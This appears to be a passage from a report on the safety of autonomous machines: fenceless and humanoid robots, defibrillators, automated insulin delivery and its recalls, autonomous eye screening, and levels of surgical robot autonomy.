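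Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes Sick's camera, whose PL c rating has the same limitation. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* reports that Sonair's sensor reaches the default level, with a dangerous failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Sensory Robotics (2026) also sells a certified system, which measures distances with light and slows or stops an existing robot as people approach.

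The MR-1 is a complete robot arm with an advertised top speed of 10 m/s (Mantis Robotics, 2026). At that speed it would cover more than its 0.9-metre reach in a tenth of a second, so it can move that fast only when people are well away. The arm is certified to Part 1 of ISO 10218, which covers the robot itself, but the installer still has to assess the application under Part 2, including whatever the arm carries.

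Marketing can make it unclear whether a whole safety function is certified or only one of its parts. Algorized (2026) and the robot maker KUKA demonstrated an arm that uses a trained model to recognise people and predict their movements. The SIL 2 rating mentioned in the announcement belongs to the Texas Instruments radar sensor, not to the model that interprets its signals.

Larger organisations are still experimenting with AI for this purpose. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that uses cameras and AI to recognise people. In November 2026, Sick and the chip company Nvidia were still evaluating new approaches to machine safety, according to B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety*.

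### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The distance formula assumes that a robot can stop quickly and stay stopped. An ordinary robot arm stays safe even without power or working software. A humanoid that balances on two legs needs both to stay upright. If someone cuts its power, it falls over, and the fall may injure the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the *fail-passive gap*.

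They built a test cell to find out how much of the usual safety argument still applies. A Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre area. A conveyor enclosed most of the area, and a *light curtain*, a row of light beams that detects anything passing through it, guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety controller sent a radio command to the robot, which stopped and kept its balance. An operator had to clear the area and reset the system before the robot could move again.

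The robot took longer to stop than the electronics took to react. Detecting the person, processing the signal and sending the command took at most about 0.1 seconds in normal operation. The robot then needed between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. In the worst case the whole process took about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 metres. That is more than the length of the cell's shorter side, even without counting the robot's movement towards the person.

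How long the robot takes to stop depends on where it is in its stride, so better electronics would not help much. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but when one foot is in the air it usually has to complete the step first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. The separation distance therefore has to allow for the worst moment in the stride.

Ding and colleagues also interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging for a demonstration, but with only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Nobody has established how often the robot's balancing software fails, and its onboard computer is not safety-rated. Engineers could therefore use standard methods to certify the light curtain and controller, but not the stopping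 function as a whole.

The conveyor and light curtain work like a fence with an optical gate, so this robot does not share its space with people. This is a test cell, and commercial sites may separate humanoids from workers in other ways.

Designers have several alternatives to cutting the power:

- *A balanced stop*, as in the Siemens cell, keeps the motors on and holds the robot upright.
- *A controlled descent* lowers the robot to the ground before it loses its balance.
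- *A graduated response* makes the robot slow down, pause or take another route before an emergency stop becomes necessary.

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics, argues that safety systems should account for the robot's balance, the floor's friction and the number of people nearby, and exchange this information with a controller for the whole site. Such a system could avoid many unnecessary stops, but engineers must also show that each additional measurement and radio message its response depends on is reliable.

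Researchers have also applied the idea of a safe set, taken from runtime assurance, to humanoids by training a monitor to predict whether the robot can still stop without falling. Ding and colleagues point out that the monitor gives a probability, not a guarantee, so it could reduce risk without providing the evidence that certification requires.

### A standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. The original proposal, in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, explains why existing standards do not cover them. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. The proposal also states that balancing robots are already in use at industrial sites.

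ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, at which ISO's committee reviews and comments on the text. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A later part will cover installing the robots for particular tasks.

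Other groups are working on the methods that such a standard will need. An IEEE study group of more than 60 people examined how to classify humanoids, measure their stability and make their interactions with people safe. Its leader, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM, considers stability the main safety concern. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he proposes that bodies such as ASTM and IEEE define how to measure stability, while ISO and others decide how a robot should behave when it starts to lose its balance. In September 2025 he expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*), which would mean publication between March 2027 and September 2028.

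### What the evidence says about injuries

The experiments on fenceless robots measure performance more than harm. Bajrami and colleagues report productivity, Bricher and Müller report cycle times and detection errors, and Ding and colleagues report stopping times. These results help engineers set distances and speeds but cannot show whether workers suffer fewer injuries than they would with a fence.

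A useful injury record would have to include the hours people spent near the robots. Five injuries in a million shared hours would be much more worrying than five in a hundred million. To show with 95% confidence that serious injuries happen less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working near people for 2,000 hours a year, would take a year and a half to reach that total.

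For now, the main evidence that a robot arm is safe without a fence is its stopping distance, its contact measurements and the reliability of its sensors. This evidence is good for a fixed arm with a known task, but weaker for a humanoid whose balancing software can fail in ways nobody has measured.

### Do robots that learn or walk need new standards?

There is a good argument that the existing approach already covers much of what a robot can do without a fence. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, notes that a safe robot cell does not need a fence. Designers can use scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions, as long as they assess the whole application. She works for the robot maker Universal Robots and led the introduction of the earlier specification for collaborative applications. Her article covers industrial robots in general and does not discuss humanoids.

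On this view, it matters little whether a trained network planned the arm's movements, as long as an independent function limits the arm's speed and stops it at the right distance from people. Someone still has to check the arm's worst-case speed, its longest stopping time and the most dangerous load it could carry, but existing methods are suitable for all three.

Bivans and Prather think mobile robots need more than this. ISO 10218 is based on experience with arms bolted to the floor, but a humanoid can fall, or walk towards the person it is meant to avoid. Bivans has a commercial interest in new kinds of safety equipment, but the Siemens experiment supports his main point about stopping. ISO's decision to write a separate standard also suggests that its members consider the existing ones inadequate for balancing robots.

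For fixed arms with independent protection, the existing standards seem sufficient. Balancing robots need new requirements because designers cannot use the usual safe state.

General-purpose robots, with or without legs, are also difficult to assess because an assessment under ISO 10218 covers a defined use, including the task program and the workpieces. A robot that chooses its own tools may pick up a towel for one job and a knife for the next, and a force and speed that are safe with the towel may not be safe with the knife. The installer can restrict the robot to approved objects, or assume that it is always carrying the most dangerous object within its reach.

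## When may a medical device adjust treatment on its own?

An automated external defibrillator determines whether someone in cardiac arrest needs an electric shock, often before a clinician arrives. A bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the device analyses the heart's electrical rhythm. A shock can stop some very fast rhythms and ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping blood. It does not help if the heart has no electrical activity. On many models the bystander has to press a button to deliver the shock, but relies on the device's analysis to know whether one is needed.

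The American Heart Association recommends that defibrillator software recognise more than 90% of the heart rhythms that need a shock, according to *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms*. The software should also correctly reject more than 95% of the rhythms that do not need one, and more than 99% of normal rhythms. Software that advises a shock on weaker evidence will catch more fibrillation but also shock more people needlessly, so designers have to balance the two errors.

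The limits on needless shocks are stricter than those on missed shocks, which makes sense because most recordings do not call for a shock. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest outside hospital, analysed 1,600 recordings, of which only 85 called for one. Software that barely met the association's limits would miss eight or nine of those 85 and advise about 71 needless shocks, almost as many as the correct ones. The device in the study missed nine but advised only three needless shocks. Seven of the nine misses came from 12 recordings of two less common rhythms, weak fibrillation and rapid ventricular tachycardia.

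The association's test uses clean recordings, but chest compressions disturb the signal. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that one algorithm recognised all the fibrillation in clean recordings but only 72% during compressions. Filtering out the disturbance with a trained network raised this to 94%, but the algorithm then rejected 98.8% of normal rhythms, just short of the required 99%. Another design analyses the rhythm during compressions and needs only a five-second pause in them. In real cardiac arrests, it recognised 94.9% of the rhythms that needed a shock and rejected at least 99.3% of the others, according to *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*.

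A defibrillator suits the classical safety argument well because it makes one yes-or-no decision from a short recording, and experts can label thousands of recordings in advance to check its answers. A device that doses a drug, by contrast, has to choose an amount repeatedly for a patient whose response changes from day to day.

### From set rates to chosen doses

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose in the blood. Without enough insulin, glucose rises and acids can build up dangerously, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis. Too much insulin causes low glucose, called hypoglycaemia, which can make a person lose consciousness or die. An insulin pump delivers a slow background supply, called the *basal rate*, and larger single doses, called *boluses*, to cover meals and correct high glucose.

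Software has taken over these decisions in stages, broadly following an early plan that *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes.

| Stage | What the software decides | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Set rates | Nothing | Sets the basal rate and every bolus |
| Suspension | When to stop and restart insulin | Sets the basal rate and every bolus |
| Prediction and dosing | Changes to the basal rate, and often correction boluses | Enters personal settings and the carbohydrate in each meal |
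| Adaptation | Every dose, using settings it works out itself | Enters body weight and roughly describes each meal |
| Full automation | Every dose, including those for meals | Does not announce meals |

The second stage is close to the press interlock. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has a separate category for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin at specified glucose levels (FDA, *Product Classification*). This stage is still in use. On 3 February 2026, the FDA cleared Medtronic's software for acting on predicted low glucose (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). From the third stage on, the device is autonomous in a useful sense, because it selects doses to reach a glucose target without anyone approving each one.

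### Why insulin needs a cautious controller

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes the parts of a closed-loop device. A sensor takes a reading from the patient, an algorithm compares it with a target, and an *actuator* (here, the pump) delivers the treatment. The sensor then measures the patient's response, and the cycle repeats. Every step takes time. The sensor's reading lags behind the glucose level in the blood, the pump may be slow to start, and insulin under the skin takes much longer to have its full effect.

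A simplified example shows why the delay is dangerous. Suppose a person's glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), the target is 110, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 45. The correct dose is

(200 − 110) / 45 = 2 units

Half an hour later, only 0.2 units have acted, so glucose has fallen by 9, to 191. A controller that used only the new reading would give another (191 − 110) / 45 = 1.8 units. The total of 3.8 units would eventually lower glucose by 171, to 29 mg/dl, which is life-threatening. A better controller subtracts the 1.8 units of the earlier dose that have not yet acted, and gives nothing.

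An insulin controller cannot take back insulin it has already delivered, just as the Therac-25 could not take back a dose of radiation. If the controller gives too much, stopping the pump only keeps the overdose from growing, so the user has to eat or drink something sugary. Designers prefer to err towards too little because the controller can add more later. But the pump cannot stay off indefinitely, because a person with no insulin will eventually develop ketoacidosis.

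### Two large trials

Control-IQ, from Tandem Diabetes Care, is at the third stage. It adjusts the basal rate, gives correction boluses and has a separate safety module to prevent low glucose. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) compared it with a pump and glucose sensor that patients managed largely themselves. The iLet "bionic pancreas", from Beta Bionics, is at the fourth stage. It needs only the user's body weight to start, and the user describes a meal only as "usual for me", "more" or "less". *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet with the method each participant already used, plus a glucose sensor.

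Both trials randomly assigned two people to the device for each one in the comparison group. The target glucose range was 70 to 180 mg/dl, or 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre. *Glycated haemoglobin* is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

| | Control-IQ | Bionic pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 168, aged 14 to 71 | 326, aged 6 to 79 |
| Length | 6 months | 13 weeks |
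| Time in target range, device | 71% | 65% |
| Time in target range, comparison | 59% | 54% |
| Adjusted difference in glycated haemoglobin | −0.33 percentage points | −0.5 percentage points |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, device | None | 10 episodes |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, comparison | None | 3 episodes |

Each device kept people in the target range for about 2.6 more hours a day. The table does not show which device is better, because the trials had different participants and comparison groups. In the second trial, 30% of the comparison group already used a system that automated part of their dosing, mostly Control-IQ.

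The evidence on rare harms is much weaker. The 112 people who used Control-IQ for six months contributed 56 patient-years and had no severe hypoglycaemia. The rule of three, which divides three by the patient-years observed, gives an upper limit of about 5.4 episodes per 100 patient-years. This is roughly their previous rate, since six of the 112 had such an episode in the year before the trial.

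In the bionic pancreas trial, the rate of severe hypoglycaemia was 17.7 episodes per 100 participant-years with the device and 10.8 with standard care. With only 13 episodes, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial does not rule out a real increase. Russell and colleagues note that both rates were below the 24.1 found in a US diabetes registry. However, trial participants may differ from people in the registry, so the comparison within the trial is the better guide.

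The bionic pancreas group also had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, compared with two in the comparison group. Nearly all of them came from failures of the *infusion set*, the tube and cannula that carry insulin into the body. The researchers asked only the bionic pancreas group to report such failures, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in risk. The bionic pancreas group spent less time with high glucose, as measured by the sensors.

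During the Control-IQ trial, Brown and colleagues found a software error that could stop insulin for up to several hours or give a wrong bolus when delivery restarted. In March 2019, they switched off automatic dosing for 33 patients for up to four weeks, until the patients had installed a correction at home. They report no serious adverse events from the error. They included this period in their results, rightly, because such interruptions also happen in ordinary use.

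Later results agree with the trial. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found an average gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range, but no clear reduction in daytime lows. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 users for a year and found a gain in time in range of over 10 percentage points. That analysis had no comparison group and included only people with enough sensor data, but its result makes it unlikely that the benefit depended on the extra support people get in a trial.

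### Dosing for meals without being told

Users often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter it. A fully automated system has to recognise a meal from rising glucose, so it gives insulin for the meal only after the food has begun to take effect. If it reacts strongly to the first sign of a rise, it may give a large dose for a small snack.

*Fully closed-loop systems* describes Pancreas4ALL, a trial at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents used three versions of an open-source system for three days each. Users entered the exact amount of carbohydrate in one version, a rough description of the meal in another, and nothing about meals in the third. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3%, with no notable difference between versions. Very low glucose was slightly more common with the version that required exact amounts, at 1.05% of the time compared with none for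 the others.

These results are promising, but the trial was far too small to measure safety. Sixteen people for three days is 48 person-days. With no serious events in that time, the upper limit on the rate is one per person every 16 days, or about 23 a year. The registry's rate of severe hypoglycaemia was about one per person every four years.

Longer trials have tested CamAPS HX, a system from Cambridge that needs no meal announcements. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* summarises a trial of 26 adults on dialysis, who used the system for 20 days and conventional insulin treatment for another 20. Time in range was 52.8% with the system and 37.7% without it. The one episode of severe hypoglycaemia during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin, so this result may not carry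 over to type 1.

*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial in which 24 adolescents with type 1 diabetes used CamAPS HX for eight weeks. All had glycated haemoglobin above the recommended level, so they had more to gain than people who already manage their doses well. The system has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" settings, which make its dosing stronger or weaker, but the researchers told participants not to use them routinely.

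Other researchers are studying the delay. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (Thabit, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared a faster insulin with a standard one when users missed their meal boluses. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) tested how closed-loop systems responded when adolescents ate different breakfasts without announcing them. Carbohydrate-rich food usually raises glucose faster than a mixed meal, leaving the controller less time to respond.

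### Testing on simulated patients

A controller has to work for people whose responses to insulin differ widely. In the earlier example, 2 units brought glucose from 200 to 110 mg/dl. For someone twice as sensitive, the same dose would bring it down to 20 mg/dl. A person's sensitivity can also change with illness, exercise or the time of day. Testing every combination on people would be slow and dangerous, and animals respond differently from humans.

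Developers therefore test controllers on mathematical models of patients. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Its 2023 guidance states that virtual tests of other closed-loop devices can also replace or supplement animal and clinical studies if the evidence supports the model. Engineers can also connect the real device to a simulated patient, which reveals hardware faults that a fully virtual test would miss.

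The FDA asks developers to compare the model's predictions with data they did not use to build it. It also generally expects the model used for testing to differ from the one used to design the controller. If both models left out the effect of exercise, the controller could pass every test and still overdose someone during a long run. The simulator for the DART spacecraft had the same weakness.

A simulation of insulin treatment is more convincing than a simulation of a street, because it only has to reproduce how glucose responds to insulin, food and a few other influences. It is less convincing than a simulation of a rocket flight, because physiology varies more than the laws of motion. Both large trials still tested the devices on people.

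### Limits, fallbacks and alarms

The FDA recommends that developers follow IEC 60601-1-10, the technical standard for these devices, or an equivalent method. Developers specify how the whole system should respond, including how quickly it reaches the target and how far it overshoots. For example, an insulin controller that aims for 110 mg/dl and lets glucose fall to 60 mg/dl has overshot by 50 mg/dl. Developers also analyse disturbances, such as a meal or a disconnected sensor, and show that the device stays within its specification.

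Dose limits restrict the harm a wrong decision can do. The FDA suggests limits on the rate of delivery, how fast that rate can change and the total dose, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. A limit low enough to protect most people may be too low for some. In the bionic pancreas trial, two children had long periods of high glucose even though the device was giving the most insulin its algorithms allowed. Their doctors prescribed additional long-acting insulin.

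If the sensor fails, the device needs a fallback. The Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without glucose data, according to a regulatory summary on Innolitics. It then delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate. This is a good fallback because it resembles the ordinary pump treatment people used for years before automation, but it cannot respond if glucose starts to fall.

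When its glucose sensor is not working, the bionic pancreas falls back to a basal rate that it calculated while the sensor was working. It still doses for announced meals, but corrects high glucose only if the user enters a blood test result. The user has less to set up, but the fallback is less independent of the main controller, so if the device has adapted badly, the basal rate may be wrong too. Adaptation also complicates the idea of a frozen design, because engineers can freeze the method of adaptation but not the doses each user ends up with.

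Alarms depend on the user, who may be asleep or a young child. The FDA asks developers to consider how long users take to react, and to show through tests with people that relying on users is adequate protection. A closed-loop device can also hide the need for an alarm. If it keeps a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, the pressure alarm does not sound while the patient gets worse. Bainbridge described the same problem in chemical plants. The FDA's remedy is for the device to display how much treatment it has been giving and warn the user when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected.

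### Rules for mixing sensors, controllers and pumps

A user may have a sensor from one company and a pump from another. In December 2019, at Tandem's request, the FDA created a category for software that calculates doses and commands a connected pump. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the conditions, known as *special controls*. The manufacturer has to

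- provide clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the controller;
- show in a study that users can operate it safely;
- accept glucose readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that meet the FDA's requirements for connected devices, unless the FDA agrees to an alternative;
- keep treatment safe when communication fails or resumes;
- record commands, faults, alarms and lost connections;
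- agree with the other manufacturers who will investigate complaints and report injuries.

A later controller of the same type can reach the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one and meets these conditions. This is easier than the full approval process that new devices face by default. The last condition matters because the sensor, the software or the pump may cause a wrong dose, and each company may suspect another's product.

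### What has gone wrong in use

Recalls show that faults often lie outside the dosing decision. In the most harmful recent example, the fault was in a safety function. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that certain Tandem Mobi pumps could detect a blockage that did not exist, then suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The third Kairos rocket also failed because its safety system responded to a fault that did not threaten anyone, but the pumps carry the added risk that a user might sleep through the alarm while insulin stays suspended.

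An earlier software malfunction in the same model could stop insulin delivery and cut the pump's link to the glucose sensor, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*. The recall covered more than 17,700 devices, and Tandem had received four reports of serious injury by early November 2025. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) puts the recall in the most serious class.

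Two other recalls involved software used with the Dexcom G7 glucose sensor. A defect in some versions of Tandem's software could trigger an unexpected correction bolus, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. This is the most direct failure of automatic dosing among these cases, because the extra insulin can cause hypoglycaemia. In the iLet, delayed sensor readings could make it switch to dosing without glucose data, so it no longer corrected highs or reduced insulin for lows. The FDA gives the cause as "software change control", meaning how the company managed changes to its software.

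The remaining examples are physical faults. Raising or lowering Medtronic's MiniMed pumps relative to the infusion site could change how much insulin flowed, a fault the FDA attributes to their design. In 2026 Insulet found that some Omnipod Pods had a small tear in the tubing that could let insulin leak out before it reached the body. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports 24 serious events and a recall covering about 7 million Pods. The controller cannot directly detect such a leak. According to recall texts collected by Beudamed, the system may respond to the high glucose by giving more insulin until it reaches its limit, and only then alert the user.

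These counts cannot show whether automation makes people safer overall. The Tandem figure does not include how many people used the affected pumps or how many would have been injured with another treatment. Leaks and false blockage alarms can also affect pumps without automatic dosing. But the recalls do show that a trial of a few hundred people can establish a controller's average benefit and still miss faults that appear only in some batches, software versions or combinations of devices.

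### Why anaesthesia and ventilation moved more slowly

Hospital devices can also use closed-loop control. An anaesthesia machine can adjust a drug according to the electrical activity of the patient's brain, and a ventilator can adjust oxygen according to readings from a sensor on the finger. These systems have spread more slowly than automated insulin delivery, and there are several competing explanations.

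One possible explanation is that insulin dosing is a narrower task. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a system with a limited scope may be able to have more autonomy within it. This explanation fits anaesthesia, where a controller may have to put the patient to sleep, keep them asleep and wake them up, with a different algorithm for each phase. It fits oxygen control less well, because adjusting one gas to keep one reading in range is about as narrow a task as dosing insulin.

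Measurement quality is a better explanation for both. A glucose sensor measures almost the same quantity that the controller regulates. Nobody can measure depth of anaesthesia directly, and muscle relaxants or electric surgical tools can distort the brain signal used to estimate it. A finger sensor only estimates the oxygen in arterial blood, and the FDA notes that it can be less accurate at low oxygen levels, when the patient is in most danger. Hospital patients also receive several treatments at once. For example, anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, so a controller for anaesthesia can disturb one that manages blood pressure.

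Insulin takes a long time to act, so the controller has to rely on a forecast, which makes good control harder. But the delay also gives people time to notice a failure. In the Control-IQ trial, an error that could stop insulin for several hours caused no serious harm, whereas a ventilator that stopped supplying oxygen could kill within minutes.

The last explanation is who would otherwise make the decision. People with type 1 diabetes have to manage their own insulin day and night, even while asleep. The benefit of Control-IQ was greatest at 5 a.m., when the typical user's glucose was in range 89% of the time, against 62% in the comparison group. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist is already present and paying attention, so an automatic controller has to improve on an expert, and the hospital still needs that expert in case the controller fails.

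This difference probably matters most, because it affects both how large the benefit can be and how much risk is worth accepting. For the same reason, hospital systems might advance first in emergency response and surges of patients, where there may be too few specialists to adjust every machine by hand. The FDA names both as situations in which closed-loop devices could help.

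## Can a machine diagnose or operate without a clinician's decision?

A machine can already make diagnoses without a clinician's decision, within narrow limits. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician reading the images. Surgeons still control or approve the actions of surgical robots in ordinary use, and autonomous surgery "remains largely confined to academic research", according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026).

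### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes in the US have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. With IDx-DR, patients can have the examination at the primary care clinic they already visit.

Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks that they show the right part of the retina, in focus and properly exposed. A second uses trained detectors to look for signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, and combines their outputs into one of two results. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the usual advice is another examination in a year.

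Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre graded them. The AI system and the specialist centre both gave a usable result for 819 people.

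| Specialist centre's grading | Software detected disease | Software did not |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| No disease or mild disease | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the software's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23. It detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of the cases it missed were not urgent.

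The trial's statistical test was less demanding than these figures suggest, because it had to rule out only a sensitivity of 75% or less. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the specialist centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which would still have passed. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results.

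For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so they are only a rough guide.

### When the photographs are unreadable

If the photographs are not good enough, the software prompts the operator to retake them. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. About 24% of people needed the drops. After all attempts, 33 of the 852 people with a complete specialist grading still received the result "insufficient image quality".

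Ten of those 33 had the disease, bringing the total number of people with the disease to 208. If the clinic refers everyone with unreadable photographs to a specialist, 183 of the 208 (88%) get the appointment they need. If it treats unreadable photographs as showing no disease, only 173 (83%) do.

Referral is close to a safe state because, although it takes time and money, the specialist will examine the patient before treating anything. However, the quality check detects only poor photographs, so a sharp photograph of an ambiguous retina still gets one of the two definite results.

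The software also looks for only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. A patient could easily take that result to mean their eyes are healthy.

### Autonomous screening since 2018

According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the maker of IDx-DR has renamed it LumineticsCore and reports that over 1,000 clinics have it. A competitor, EyeArt, received FDA clearance in 2020. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt detected 95.7% of the disease that needed referral in 30,405 English screening episodes.

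That does not make EyeArt the better system, because sensitivity depends heavily on the test. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that newly trained staff took the clinic photographs and that staff at the specialist centre could examine more of the retina than the software could.

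The strongest argument for these systems is that they reach people who would otherwise not be examined. Suppose 100 people have the disease and only 50 go to a specialist. A perfect examination would find 50 cases, while software with a sensitivity of 87% would find 87 if all 100 people used it. In a randomised trial called ACCESS, autonomous screening did raise the share of young people with diabetes who completed an examination, to 100%. But patients benefit only if they then go to the specialist.

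*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that systems that work without a clinician also give up any continual feedback on their results. If no one reads the photographs of people the software clears, a clinic may not learn of a missed case until the patient's sight gets worse.

Newer systems use simpler equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor to IDx-DR with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph of each eye and covers less of the retina. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. The team includes employees of the company that makes AEYE-DS.

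### Six levels of surgical autonomy

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for medical robots, which many writers on surgery now use.

- *Level 0, no autonomy*: the robot only follows the surgeon's movements.
- *Level 1, robot assistance*: the surgeon has continuous control, and the robot gives some guidance or support.
- *Level 2, task autonomy*: the robot carries out a particular task when the surgeon starts it.
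- *Level 3, conditional autonomy*: the robot proposes a plan, and carries it out once the surgeon has approved it.
- *Level 4, high autonomy*: the robot makes the plan, carries it out and changes it as needed, while a surgeon supervises.
- *Level 5, full autonomy*: the robot operates without a human.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues identified 49 robots with FDA clearances between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Their version of the scale has no level 0, so level 1 includes robots such as the da Vinci, which the surgeon controls entirely. Of the three at level 3, one mills bone for joint replacements, one takes samples from the prostate and one harvests hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

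*Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine cuts the tissue itself while the surgeon watches. But the surgeon first approves the plan for the bone or sets the laser's parameters, and the machine then follows a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues' lower placement therefore seems right. Much of this work is closer to automatic than autonomous, and it suits bone because bone keeps its shape and the surgeon can hold it still. Soft tissue stretches, slides and bleeds, so a plan made before the operation soon goes out of date.

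### Sewing intestine and clipping a gallbladder

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the leading early attempt at autonomous surgery on soft tissue. It sewed two ends of intestine together, a task in which a badly placed stitch can cause a leak. In 2022 its developers reported keyhole operations on four pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* states that STAR's stitches were more consistent in spacing and depth than those of expert surgeons. A human approved the plan before the robot carried it out, so *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* places STAR at level 3.

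STAR's finished stitches can be consistent even though it often needed more than one attempt to place them. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that it placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt in live animals. It averaged 0.34 hesitations per stitch, which would be about seven for a join of 20 stitches.

STAR relied on planning software written by engineers and on markers attached to the tissue. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), from Johns Hopkins University, instead learned from examples. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on gallbladders removed from pigs. The robot performed only one part of the operation, closing off the duct and artery with clips and cutting them.

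The system has two trained networks. The upper one takes camera images and outputs a plain-language instruction, either for the next task or for a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower one turns the instruction into movements. Johns Hopkins' *SRT-H* (2025) reports training on about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

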